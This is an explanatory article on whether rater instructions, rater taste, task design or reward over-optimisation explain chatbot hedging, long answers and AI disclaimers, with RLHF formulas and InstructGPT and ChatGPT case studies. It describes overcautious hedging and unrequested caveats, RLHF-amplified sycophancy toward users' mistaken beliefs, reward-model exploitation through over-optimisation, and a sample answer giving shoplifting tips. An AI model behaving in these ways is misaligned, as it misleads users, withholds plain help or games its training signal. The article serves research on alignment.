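# Chatbot hedging, verbosity and AI disclaimers: how far rater instructions explain them

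## How a rater's instruction can reach a chatbot's wording

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers turn a language model into an assistant through further training, in which paid people write sample answers and judge the model's own. Users have long complained that these assistants hedge, write too much, and announce that they are AI. Developers have sometimes attributed such habits to the judging. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, researchers at OpenAI suspected that the model over-hedged partly because they had told the judges to reward humility about what one knows. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT later that year, it attributed long answers partly to trainers who preferred them.

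All three habits fit into one short reply. Suppose a user asks whether bread can go in the freezer, and a chatbot produces this invented answer:

> As an AI language model, I have no first-hand experience of freezing food. Whether bread freezes well may depend on several factors, including the type of loaf, your freezer and your personal preferences. Many people find that it does, though results can vary. Bread is a staple in many cultures, and freezing is a popular way to preserve food. In summary, freezing bread could be a suitable option, but you may wish to consult a food-safety professional.

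The opening sentence is an AI disclaimer, a statement by the chatbot that it is an AI or a language model, used here to explain a limit. "May depend" and "results can vary" are hedges, meaning wording that weakens a claim or leaves the answer open. The reply also takes nearly eighty words when "Yes, wrap it well" would have been enough. A judge who preferred it for its length would be showing length bias, a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. The closing advice to see a professional is a caveat, an added warning or qualification similar to a hedge. Any of these can be appropriate; a doctor who is unsure, for example, should say so. They count as habits when they appear whether or not the question calls for them.

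### The training steps

A rater, also called a labeler, annotator, reviewer or trainer, is a person whom a developer pays to write or judge model answers for training. Rater instructions are the written guidance on what counts as a good answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and wrote detailed instructions for each task. Staff also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and revised the instructions as the project went on. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), the guidelines covered a few categories of request, and staff met reviewers weekly to clarify them. Some of the guidance was as general as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", which can easily produce hedges that nobody specifically requested.

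Raters then write demonstrations, which are answers for the model to imitate. OpenAI's set for InstructGPT covered about 13,000 prompts. Demonstrations are the most direct way a habit can reach the model. If raters open their answers with an AI disclaimer, because the instructions ask for one or because they think it is honest, the model learns to do the same, even if no rater ever ranks an answer with a disclaimer above one without. Demonstrations also help set how often the model hedges before training with rewards begins, and that starting rate matters a good deal.

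Raters next compare answers to the same prompt and judge which is better. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Raters choose only among answers the model produced, so at this step they can introduce a preference for a phrase that none of them wrote. The InstructGPT paper reports that raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Many pairs must therefore be close calls, which a line in the instructions or a liking for thorough-looking prose may be enough to decide.

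The developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers to predict which one raters would prefer. The training data include the answers and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it. One rater may choose a hedged answer because the instructions said to reward caution, and another because it had the right date, but both votes look the same in the data. If hedged answers win more often than plain ones, for whatever reasons, the reward model can end up giving hedging itself a higher score.

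In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot answers thousands of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters take no part in this step. OpenAI ran it on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so no one could correct the reward model if it scored a misplaced hedge too highly. This step can therefore turn a slight preference in the ratings into a stronger habit.

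### Why a slight preference can become a fixed habit

How much it grows is a matter of two formulas. Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It gives each answer a score r and takes the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B to be

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Solve this for the scores, and the gap between them is the logarithm of the odds. If A wins a share p of comparisons, then

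r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Reinforcement learning pushes for high scores, but developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. (Some papers use β for the inverse, so that a large β there means weak restraint.) The best possible solution has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used to train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model:

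new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(r / β) / Z.

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one.

If raters prefer the hedged answer in 60% of comparisons, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Dividing the formula for hedged answers by the formula for plain ones cancels Z and shows that training multiplies the odds of hedging by exp(0.405/β). A model that starts out hedging 20% of the time has odds of 0.25. With β = 1, the odds rise to 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a rate of about 27%. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the model ends up hedging about 94% of the time. The results for other preferences follow, also starting from 20%.

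| Raters prefer the hedged answer in | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of comparisons | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 55% | 23% | 27% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 14% | 10% | 0.4% |

These numbers are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that all hedged answers get one score and all plain answers another, that the reward model matches the raters exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these assumptions, so 94% is not a forecast for any product.

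Still, the arithmetic shows that the excess comes from the training objective, which has no term for matching the raters' 60–40 split. The hedged answer scores a little higher on every prompt of this sort, so training always pushes toward it, and only the penalty resists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes the limiting case, in which β approaches zero and the model produces only the highest-scoring answers among those the starting model could have given. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, concludes that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can become large ones in the chatbot.

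By the table's figures, if a change of instructions moved raters from 60% to 40%, hedging would drop from 94% to almost nothing at the weakest penalty. Instructions that have a modest effect on raters could therefore have a large effect on the chatbot. This is probably the best theoretical reason to take rater instructions seriously as a cause, but it applies equally to every other small influence on raters.

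Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, but their central theorem covers any trait an answer can have. Reward-based training makes a trait more common when the trait goes together with high reward among the starting model's own answers. The size of the shift also depends on how much the trait varies among those answers. This training cannot make a phrase more common if the starting model never produces it; the phrase has to come from demonstrations or other text.

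Light training can discourage hedging even when raters prefer hedged answers in most comparisons. Its effect depends on the average log odds over pairs, which a few lopsided losses can pull down sharply. Suppose nine out of ten hedged answers to a prompt each beat the plain ones 60% of the time, while the tenth, which is extremely evasive, wins only 2% of the time. Hedged answers then win 54% of comparisons, yet their average reward is slightly lower than that of plain answers (0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 3.89 ≈ −0.02). Light training would therefore discourage hedging a little, though harder training would still come to favor the nine hedged answers that usually win.

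Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism with publicly available reward models. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As a simple substitute for training, they then had a model write several candidate answers and kept the one with the highest score. Agreement with the user rose with the number of candidates on prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher on average, and fell where correcting answers had. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and the researchers did not count hedges, so the study supports the mechanism but does not measure how much of any chatbot's hedging comes from it.

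### When the score and the raters part company

In the worked example, the reward model correctly reflects raters' slight preference for the hedged answer, and training turns that preference into a near-constant habit. Over-optimisation is a different failure, in which the chatbot is trained so hard on the reward model's score that its answers exploit the reward model's errors and get worse by human judgment. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. An overfitted model does badly on fresh examples of its task, whereas an over-optimised model keeps earning higher scores, even on fresh prompts, while its users like it less.

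Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgments cost too much for the purpose, so they let one large "gold" reward model play the part of the raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller proxy models. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and scored the results with both. The proxy's score kept climbing while the gold score climbed, peaked and fell. When they simply picked the best of n candidate answers, the gold score followed the curve

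gold score = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the entire gain has gone. Reinforcement learning gave a different curve with the same rise and fall. The penalty for drifting acted much like stopping early: it did not buy a better gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

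More ratings help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that, in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best attainable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. Bigger reward models also help. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), performance dropped sharply as β shrank with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but dropped less with a 70-billion-parameter one.

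Lambert lists hedging and the phrase "As an AI language model" among the signs of over-optimisation in early chatbots. This is an experienced practitioner's interpretation, but the same habits would appear if training had accurately amplified a slight preference among raters. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to have the raters compare hedged and plain answers after training. Over-optimisation is the more likely cause if they now prefer the plain answers, whereas a continued preference for the hedged ones would mean that the reward model had captured their preference correctly.

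### Rival causes of the same habit

At least six different histories could lie behind the reply about frozen bread, alone or in combination.

- The instruction text may have asked for it, for example by telling raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty.
- Rater taste is what raters prefer whether or not the instructions ask for it. Lambert observes that longer answers strike average users as more thorough and trustworthy. Taste is not wholly independent of the developer, since OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats shifts in the raters' state as a further source of bias, with a trigger of its own.
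- Task design covers features of the rating job other than its instructions. A rater who judges one message at a time never finds out how tiresome a disclaimer becomes by the tenth. The way a developer combines votes, which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, treats as a separate decision from the wording of the instructions, matters as well. If three raters vote independently and the developer records only the majority, a 60% preference turns into 65%, and the reward gap grows from 0.405 to 0.61 before training has begun.
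- Over-optimisation can inflate a trait that raters do not want, if the reward model has come to score it too highly.
- Text copied from other chatbots brings the phrase in ready-made. A developer may train on a rival's answers deliberately, or sweep them up along with the rest of the web.
- Pretraining, the initial round of learning to predict large quantities of text, exposes the model to all the qualifications that people write. OpenAI mixed some of this text back into InstructGPT's later training, and its researchers warned that doing so might make unwanted behaviours more likely if the text contained them.

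These causes can also work in sequence. A model might learn a phrase from copied text, raters might slightly favor it because of their own taste, and reinforcement learning might then make it more frequent. When that happens, it may be more useful to ask whether the habit would have appeared under a different instruction than to look for a single cause.

### Four links from instruction to habit

A rater instruction explains a chatbot's habit only if four things are true, each of which needs its own evidence: raters were instructed to favor the trait, their ratings followed the instruction, the reward model learned that preference, and changing the instruction changes the chatbot's habit.

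Documents can show whether the instruction asked for the trait, but the text must be the version that raters used when they produced the training data, since instructions change during a project. Even if a published excerpt lacks the request, staff may have made it in a meeting or a chat room. A developer's statement that it gave such an instruction is decent evidence that it did, but much weaker evidence for the other three links.

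Raters might prefer hedged answers even without being told to, so testing whether ratings followed the instruction requires randomly assigning raters to two versions of the instructions and giving both groups the same pairs of answers, ideally pairs that differ only in the hedge. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) comes close to this design, in research on datasets that crowdworkers wrote for testing language models. Patterns from the examples in the workers' instructions recurred in 60.5% of the items they produced, and when the researchers removed the examples from the instructions for two of the datasets, the most common pattern became substantially rarer. So instructions can strongly influence what workers write, but these results don't establish whether a general rule, as opposed to an example, has a similar effect on how they judge answers.

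The reward model is easier to examine. A researcher can add a hedge or a disclaimer to an answer and see whether the score goes up. But tracing a higher score to the instruction would require two reward models, each trained on ratings made under a different version of the instruction. OpenAI ran a different check on InstructGPT. It split its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the raters used in training to 69.6% on the held-out group. The reward models had evidently learned something the raters shared, but all the groups worked on one project with common guidance, so it could have been the instructions or a common taste.

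The strongest evidence would come from training two chatbots whose rater instructions differ in only one clause, then counting how often each one hedges. Comparing successive releases of a product is weaker evidence, because developers usually change many things at once. If a developer adds a rule against hedging and the hedges disappear, this shows that instructions can suppress the habit, but not that an earlier instruction created it, since the new rule would work just as well against a habit that came from raters' taste or pretraining. To test whether the earlier instruction created the habit, someone has to remove that instruction without replacing it. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper called for more study of how different instruction sets and interface designs affect the ratings and, through them, the model's behaviour.

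## InstructGPT: over-hedging and the instruction to reward humility

In January 2022, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a further-trained version of its language model GPT-3. The company said it was much better than GPT-3 at following instructions and made it the default model for customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the mistakes InstructGPT still made, along with invented facts. When asked a simple question, the model sometimes responded that there was no one answer and gave several, even when one was fairly clear from the context.

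Their example is a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT's answer opened with the claim that nobody could accurately predict the result because there were too many unpredictable factors. It then listed some of them, including the weight of the cannonball, the material of the pumpkin, and the distance between the two at the moment of impact, although that distance is always zero. The likely outcomes, which ranged from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it, came after more than seventy words. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. GPT-3's answer was unhedged but far worse, since it described the pumpkin as a strong magnet that would pull the cannonball in.

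Other samples in the paper contain similar hedging. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT answered "There is no clear answer to this question" and then cited the theories of unnamed experts. Asked how to steal from a grocery store, it warned that there was no guaranteed way to do so, then gave tips. The researchers used the sock answer to illustrate a different fault, accepting a false premise, which they attributed to a shortage of prompts with false premises in the training data. An answer can evidently have both faults, which makes it hard to separate the two explanations.

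These samples show that the habit existed, but not how common it was. The researchers chose the pumpkin and sock prompts to show the faults, although they did not hand-pick the answers. An account of a talk by the paper's first author, Long Ouyang, also lists inappropriate hedging among the model's oddities, along with trouble handling yes/no questions. The account appeared on Scale Events, a site run by Scale AI, which supplied some of the raters.

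### What the researchers suspected

The researchers "suspect" that the hedging arises "partly because we instruct labelers to reward epistemic humility", meaning honesty about the limits of what one knows. As a result, they wrote, raters "may tend to reward outputs that hedge", and the reward model picks this up. This is a guess about one cause, and they did not name the others.

The guess is compatible with two explanations. A humble answer sounds only as confident as current knowledge justifies, so a humble answer to the pumpkin question could be as short as "It would most likely explode." Raters might have overlooked this and rewarded cautious wording on any question. Alternatively, they might have rewarded hedges only on questions that were really uncertain, while the reward model, which wasn't given their reasons, learned to score cautious wording highly in general. The instruction would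 be a cause in both cases, but the raters would have made a mistake only in the first.

The researchers' proposed remedy fits the second explanation better. They believed that adversarial data collection could dramatically reduce the hedging. In this procedure, people look for the prompts on which a model behaves worst, raters label the results, and the developer adds them to the training data. This would supply many pairs in which the hedged answer is plainly worse, which would help correct a reward model that had generalised too far. But if the raters themselves were rewarding too many hedges, more ratings under the same instruction would probably repeat the error. The obvious fix would then be to reword the instruction, which the researchers did not suggest.

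### The instructions that OpenAI published

An appendix to the paper contains about a page of rater instructions, which don't include a humility clause. OpenAI asked raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. Its examples of helpful behaviour include "Not giving overly long or rambling answers". Under truthfulness, OpenAI told raters that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should refute the premise, since she never went to jail, rather than say "It's not totally clear".

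A rater following this text would have good reason to mark down the pumpkin answer for rambling. The sock answer has almost exactly the same fault as the Clinton example. On its face, then, the published text does not fit the researchers' explanation well.

Parts of it could still favor hedging. OpenAI warned raters against "information with questionable authenticity", and for most tasks it put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. This favors vague answers, which are rarely false, over clear ones that might be wrong. As an exception, OpenAI told raters to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as giving medical or legal advice. The exception favors the direct answer about the pumpkin, but it wouldn't apply to a question about chest pain, where a careful rater could choose the hedged answer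 without any instruction to reward humility.

None of this refutes the researchers, because the excerpt they printed comes from the final evaluations, in which raters judged the finished models, and the instructions that matter are those used to produce the training data. OpenAI revised its guidance between the two stages, and at least one change was large. It had raters treat helpfulness as the most important criterion while producing the training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluations. OpenAI could also have dropped a humility clause, or staff could have given the instruction only in the chat room.

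The priority on helpfulness makes the explanation a little harder to accept. A long answer that avoids a simple question isn't very helpful, so raters who put helpfulness first should have ranked it low. If the humility instruction produced the habit anyway, raters must have either thought the hedged answers were helpful or given the instruction a lot of weight despite the official order of priorities. Perhaps the hedged answers were compared with worse ones. An evasive reply about a pumpkin would deservedly beat a reply about magnets, and the reward model would then have learned from a comparison in which hedging won for a good reason.

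OpenAI released fuller instructions through the project's public code repository, which links to two documents. One covers the final evaluations on customers' prompts, and the other covers rating toxic language. Because both concern evaluation, even an instruction to reward humility in the first would not show that raters had it when they ranked answers for training. The toxicity instructions, which the paper prints in full, cover rudeness and how plausibly a text continues, and don't mention uncertainty.

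Other projects borrowed from this public material, including *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, a short guide by Lambert (2023). Raters use an eight-point scale to choose between two answers, and "helpful" means whichever answer they personally find more useful. The guide mentions a few faults, such as only promising to do the task, but nothing about humility or uncertainty. So a developer could draw on OpenAI's public guidelines without passing on the instruction that OpenAI's researchers blamed. If a chatbot trained under a guide like this one hedged too much, the raters' own taste would be a more plausible explanation.

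### What is known about the raters

The researchers' statement supports the first of the four links, that the instruction asked for the trait. The second link, that ratings followed the instruction, has much less support. In a voluntary survey of the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI recruited through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, all 19 who responded agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made their job clear. This is encouraging, but fewer than half of the contractors answered, and people who find a job clear can still neglect one clause of a long guide.

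The selection of raters offers a rival explanation. Candidates had to write answers to sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and OpenAI looked for an average score of about 6 out of 7. It also looked for 75% agreement with its researchers when candidates ranked answers. Such a test might favor people who like carefully qualified prose, in which case the raters could have rewarded hedges with no instruction to do so. (Later studies have found that raters often mark down expressions of uncertainty, so this can't be taken for granted either.)

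OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers, without the screening test, and used none of their ratings for training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters did, so the model's overall appeal did not depend on the screening. But the comparison was too coarse to show anything about hedging, because InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 in so many other ways.

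The original raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the second group 77.3%. To get a feel for the first figure, suppose that every pair of answers is equally contested and that each rater independently picks the more popular answer with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726,

which gives p ≈ 0.84. On these assumptions, about five raters in six would choose the same answer. Real pairs vary a great deal, with near-unanimity on some and an even split on others, so the overall figure is no guide to how divided the raters were over hedges.

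The training data can't settle that either, because most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to keep costs down. If one rater took humility to mean cautious wording and another took it to mean accuracy about one's own knowledge, their disagreement would seldom show up on the same prompt. One rater's reading could also decide many pairs at once. If a rater ranks nine answers and four of them hedge, 20 of the resulting 36 pairs compare a hedged answer with a plain one, and all 20 depend on that rater's view. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging over the pairs from each prompt when they trained the reward model, so a ranking of nine answers counted no more than a ranking of four.

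### What the reward model could have learned

The third link is that the reward model learned the preference. In the cross-validation described earlier, the reward models predicted raters' choices about as well as a second rater did, with 72.4% accuracy for raters in the training groups and 69.6% for the others. The model could therefore plausibly have learned a preference for hedges, if raters shared one.

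Yet these percentages are almost useless for finding out whether it did. Suppose hedging decides the raters' choice in 5% of pairs, and they prefer the hedged answer in 60% of those. A reward model that has learned this preference gets 60% of these pairs right, and one that has learned the opposite gets 40% right. Over the whole dataset, their accuracy differs by only one percentage point (0.05 × 0.20), while the margins of error on OpenAI's two figures were 0.4 and 0.9 points. OpenAI could easily have tested this directly by adding a hedge to an answer and scoring it again, but the paper reports no such test.

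Even a weak preference for hedging could have had a noticeable effect if it reached the reward model. OpenAI set the penalty β at 0.02, a fifth of the lowest value in the previous section's table. At that value, the same formula predicts that a 51–49 preference for hedged answers would raise hedging from 20% to 65%. The real shift would have been smaller, because the formula assumes that training runs all the way to the optimum, whereas OpenAI stopped after 256,000 sampled answers and mixed in ordinary text that pulled the model in another direction. OpenAI had a reason to set β so low, since raters gave the best scores to models trained with values between about 0.01 and 0.02.

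TruthfulQA, a test of 817 short questions, offers the closest thing to a measurement of evasiveness. Many of the questions invite a popular misconception. Automatic judges decided whether each answer was true and whether it was also informative. Subtracting the share of answers that were both true and informative from the share that were true gives the share that were true but uninformative, such as "I have no comment". The table shows this share for the largest models under three kinds of prompt. In the second and third, the researchers told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain.

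| Model | Sample questions and answers | Samples plus "no comment" instruction | "No comment" instruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.3% | 19.6% | 34.4% |
| Demonstrations only | 24.4% | 64.6% | 40.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, no ordinary text mixed in | 0.3% | 35.6% | 49.7% |
| InstructGPT | 2.3% | 29.5% | 32.1% |

Without the "no comment" instruction, InstructGPT almost never gave an uninformative answer, while the model trained only on demonstrations gave one about a quarter of the time. If the reward model simply gave high scores to non-answers, one would expect the opposite. In the last column, however, the model trained with no ordinary text mixed in was more evasive than the demonstrations-only model.

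These numbers support only tentative conclusions. The pumpkin answer contains the right outcome, so a judge might well count it as informative. The demonstrations-only model in the table also had a different training schedule from the model on which OpenAI began reinforcement learning. In their acknowledgements, the researchers thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains from reinforcement learning. Still, the results are some evidence against the crudest version of the explanation, in which raters learned to like "I don't know" and the model learned to produce it. OpenAI did not count how often the model showed a different behaviour, listing many possible answers to a question that has one.

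### Signs of other causes

The researchers offer the instruction to reward humility only as "partly" explaining the over-hedging. The raters' demonstrations are unlikely to explain the rest, judging by the five that the paper prints beside the models' answers. None of them hedges. One prompt asks for a simple explanation of the "anxiety lump" people feel under stress. The rater's demonstration immediately attributes it to muscular tension and the vagus nerve. InstructGPT's answer begins with "a variety of factors that may impact" the lump and never really explains it. Another prompt asks for one good and one bad sign in a passage about employment. The rater gave two facts with figures, while InstructGPT wrote of what the evidence "could be".

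The demonstrations were also mostly short. The median length was 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) for prompts that contractors wrote and 39 for customers' prompts. That leaves little room for a survey of possible factors, although five printed examples and some length statistics can't rule out hedging elsewhere among the roughly 13,000 demonstrations.

Pretraining is a better candidate explanation. GPT-3's answer about the anxiety lump, which no rater had influenced, refers to "a number of different things that can cause anxiety and stress" and lists causes from lack of sleep to car accidents. The web is full of articles written in this style. For training to reinforce it, raters would only have had to prefer it slightly to the model's other outputs, and they might have done so because it was more coherent.

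The rating form may have contributed too. Before ranking the answers to a prompt, raters scored each one from 1 to 7 and ticked yes-or-no boxes. Most of the boxes concerned obvious faults, such as violent content or harmful advice, but two asked whether the answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgment. Because these appeared in the same list as hallucination and abuse, raters could easily have concluded that OpenAI disapproved of answers that take a stand. This is speculation, and it would explain evasive answers about politics better than evasive answers about pumpkins. The researchers had this sort of influence in mind when they called for study of interface designs as well as instruction sets.

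### The comparison that is missing

This case provides no evidence for the fourth link, that the habit changes when the instruction changes. OpenAI tried no alternative instruction. The form also had no box for hedging, so OpenAI could not report how often its models hedged, or whether the rate rose between the demonstrations and the end of reinforcement learning. Later models are a poor substitute because OpenAI changed other things as well. For instance, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that text-davinci-002 learned from the same human feedback data by a method other than RLHF.

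A second training run would have been feasible. By the researchers' figures, the largest InstructGPT model needed 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. Collecting new rankings was probably the bigger obstacle, since the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

The second link would have been much easier to test, since the randomised trial of two sets of instructions described earlier involves no training. By a standard calculation, about 390 comparisons with the humility instruction and 390 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hedged answers' win rate from 60% to 50%. That assumes the comparisons are independent, but 390 choices made by twenty people would not be, so a proper test would need more comparisons and preferably more raters.

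## ChatGPT at launch: long answers and the trainers who preferred them

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, ten months after InstructGPT, and again published a list of the model's faults. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that ChatGPT was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases, including a reminder that it was a language model. The company blamed both faults on over-optimisation and on biases in the training data, explaining that "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive".

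The researchers had pointed to something they told raters to reward as a reason for InstructGPT's hedging. For ChatGPT's long answers, OpenAI pointed to what raters preferred and mentioned no instruction to be thorough. Calling the preference a bias also suggests that the company hadn't asked for it.

The little that OpenAI had published about length fits this reading, since the InstructGPT excerpt discourages overlong or rambling answers. If ChatGPT's trainers had similar instructions, they rewarded length despite them, and their own taste would be the natural explanation. But the excerpt comes from the final evaluations of an earlier model, and ChatGPT's own rater instructions on length are not public. The launch post is weak evidence that those instructions favored detail, since it describes InstructGPT as trained to "provide a detailed response". OpenAI wrote that line for the public,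 but if it wanted detailed answers, it may well have told its raters.

The trainers' apparent preference for long answers could also partly reflect a preference for better ones. OpenAI's post compares how InstructGPT and ChatGPT responded to a request to tell the user about Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT's answer accepted the premise and ran to 45 words. ChatGPT's ran to 180, of which the first 23 pointed out that Columbus died in 1506 and the rest imagined his surprise at smartphones, skyscrapers and his own reputation. A sensible rater would choose ChatGPT's answer for its first sentence. A reward model given that choice without the reason would receive one more example of a long answer being preferred to a short one. If better answers also tended to be longer in ChatGPT's training data, trainers could have "preferred longer answers" without caring about length. OpenAI gave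 no figures that would settle this.

It also did not estimate how much of the verbosity came from the trainers and how much from over-optimisation, or report whether trainers still chose the longer answers after training. Knowing that would have helped to separate the two causes.

The launch statement therefore provides no evidence for the instruction's role in the first of the four links. It does state that raters preferred longer answers and that the model learned this preference in training. The second claim is plausible, because *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports a strong correlation between answer length and reward scores in other models.

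### What the trainers saw

According to OpenAI's brief description of the rating job, trainers held conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI then picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. It repeated this process several times. Trainers could consider the conversation up to the selected message, but not how the user would have replied to each alternative, because no such replies existed.

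ChatGPT could also have learned to write long answers earlier in training, from the demonstrations. Trainers wrote both sides of sample conversations, and OpenAI gave them model-written suggestions to help with their replies. If a trainer accepted a long suggestion, it became an example for the next model to imitate. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, in which demonstrations were mostly short, so the net effect is hard to guess.

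John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, gave a fuller account in May 2024 in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that chatbots might be verbose because raters choose the wordier answer, or because pretraining makes a model tend to keep generating text. Schulman did not address the second idea, but he thought there "might be some biases in the labeling" and pointed to training on one message at a time. When someone sees only one message, an answer that covers every possibility looks more complete than a clarifying question or a short reply that invites a follow-up.

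This connects two faults that OpenAI had listed separately at launch. The company had written that ChatGPT would ideally ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, but usually guessed what the user meant. It offered no cause. On Schulman's account, the rating job could produce both the guessing and the length, because raters see a question as an unfinished answer and a survey of possibilities as a finished one. (ChatGPT could ask when it had to. In the first sample conversation in the launch post, it responds to some broken code by asking what the code is supposed to do.)

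Schulman also wondered whether preferences depend on how fast the text appears. People waiting for each word will want the chatbot to get to the point, but if a page of text arrives at once, they may not mind boilerplate they can skim. So if raters see finished answers while users watch them appear, the raters will object to length less than users do. OpenAI did not say whether its trainers saw finished answers or watched them appear.

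Other parts of the interview support rater taste as an explanation. Schulman said people do like bullet points and "big info dumps". He also recalled that earlier raters had found it confusing to judge whether a model had completed a text helpfully, whereas with chat they had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like. That made the ratings more consistent in spirit but left more to intuition. He thought reward models learn many subtleties of preference that would be hard to put into an instruction manual. If so, a chatbot can acquire habits from its raters that are not in the guidelines.

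Schulman said it was "not completely clear" how much of chatbots' shared style was a quirk of the training process and how much was what people actually want. That distinction depends on people having settled preferences that ratings can measure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often form a preference on the spot, from cues in how they are asked. In two datasets of ratings, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Opinions about length may be steadier than opinions about harm, but if they aren't, the answer to Schulman's question will vary with the rating form.

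### One vague question, judged twice

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of moss. One candidate reply is a ten-word question: "Where is it growing: lawn, patio, roof or somewhere else?" The other is a six-part overview, with 70 words each on lawns, patios, roofs, walls, trees and flowerpots.

A rater who sees only these two messages can easily choose the overview over the question, because only the overview contains advice. Even a rater who dislikes padding might pick it, since one of its parts is probably the right one.

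If the conversation continues and the user replies "The patio", the chatbot gives the 70 words on patios. The user has then read 80 words instead of 420, which saves 85 seconds at four words a second, minus the few seconds spent replying. This change in task design alone may lead the same rater, with the same instructions and the same dislike of padding, to vote for the question.

The comparison also helps separate the other explanations. If the rater sees the whole conversation and still prefers the overview, the cause is probably her taste. If she prefers the question but marks it down because the guidelines require a complete answer, the cause is the instruction.

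Judging whole conversations won't always favor the clarifying question, though. A user who spots the heading "Patios" can skip the other five parts of the overview, which then takes little longer to read and saves a reply. If nearly everyone who asks about moss has it on the lawn, a plain answer about lawns is better than both.

### Does the unit of judgment change the verdict?

An experiment on a much older kind of chatbot suggests that it can. In *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), human judges compared two dialogue systems, one of which was trained for long-term reward over a conversation. The table shows how that system did against the other.

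| What judges saw | What they compared | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | General quality | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single replies | Which is easier to respond to | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Five-turn conversations | General quality | 72% | 12% | 16% |

Only the instruction changed between the first two rows, and the verdict shifted noticeably. Moving from single replies to conversations had a larger effect, raising the system's share of wins from 53% to 86%, excluding ties. A small advantage in each reply, added up over five turns, would not explain this rise, because a majority of five independent votes at 53% would favor the system only about 55% of the time. The judges were evidently responding to something that single replies didn't show them. These results don't measure length, so they don't show whether it played a part.

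More recent work has concentrated on clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, "speculate", much as Schulman did, that chatbots seldom ask because raters judge a reply only by what came before it. They trained three small models on comparisons that took later turns into account. Simulated users answered each clarifying question, and the chatbot then gave its final answer. The preferred first reply was the one that led the most simulated users to the answer they wanted. Ties went to direct answers, to discourage needless questions.

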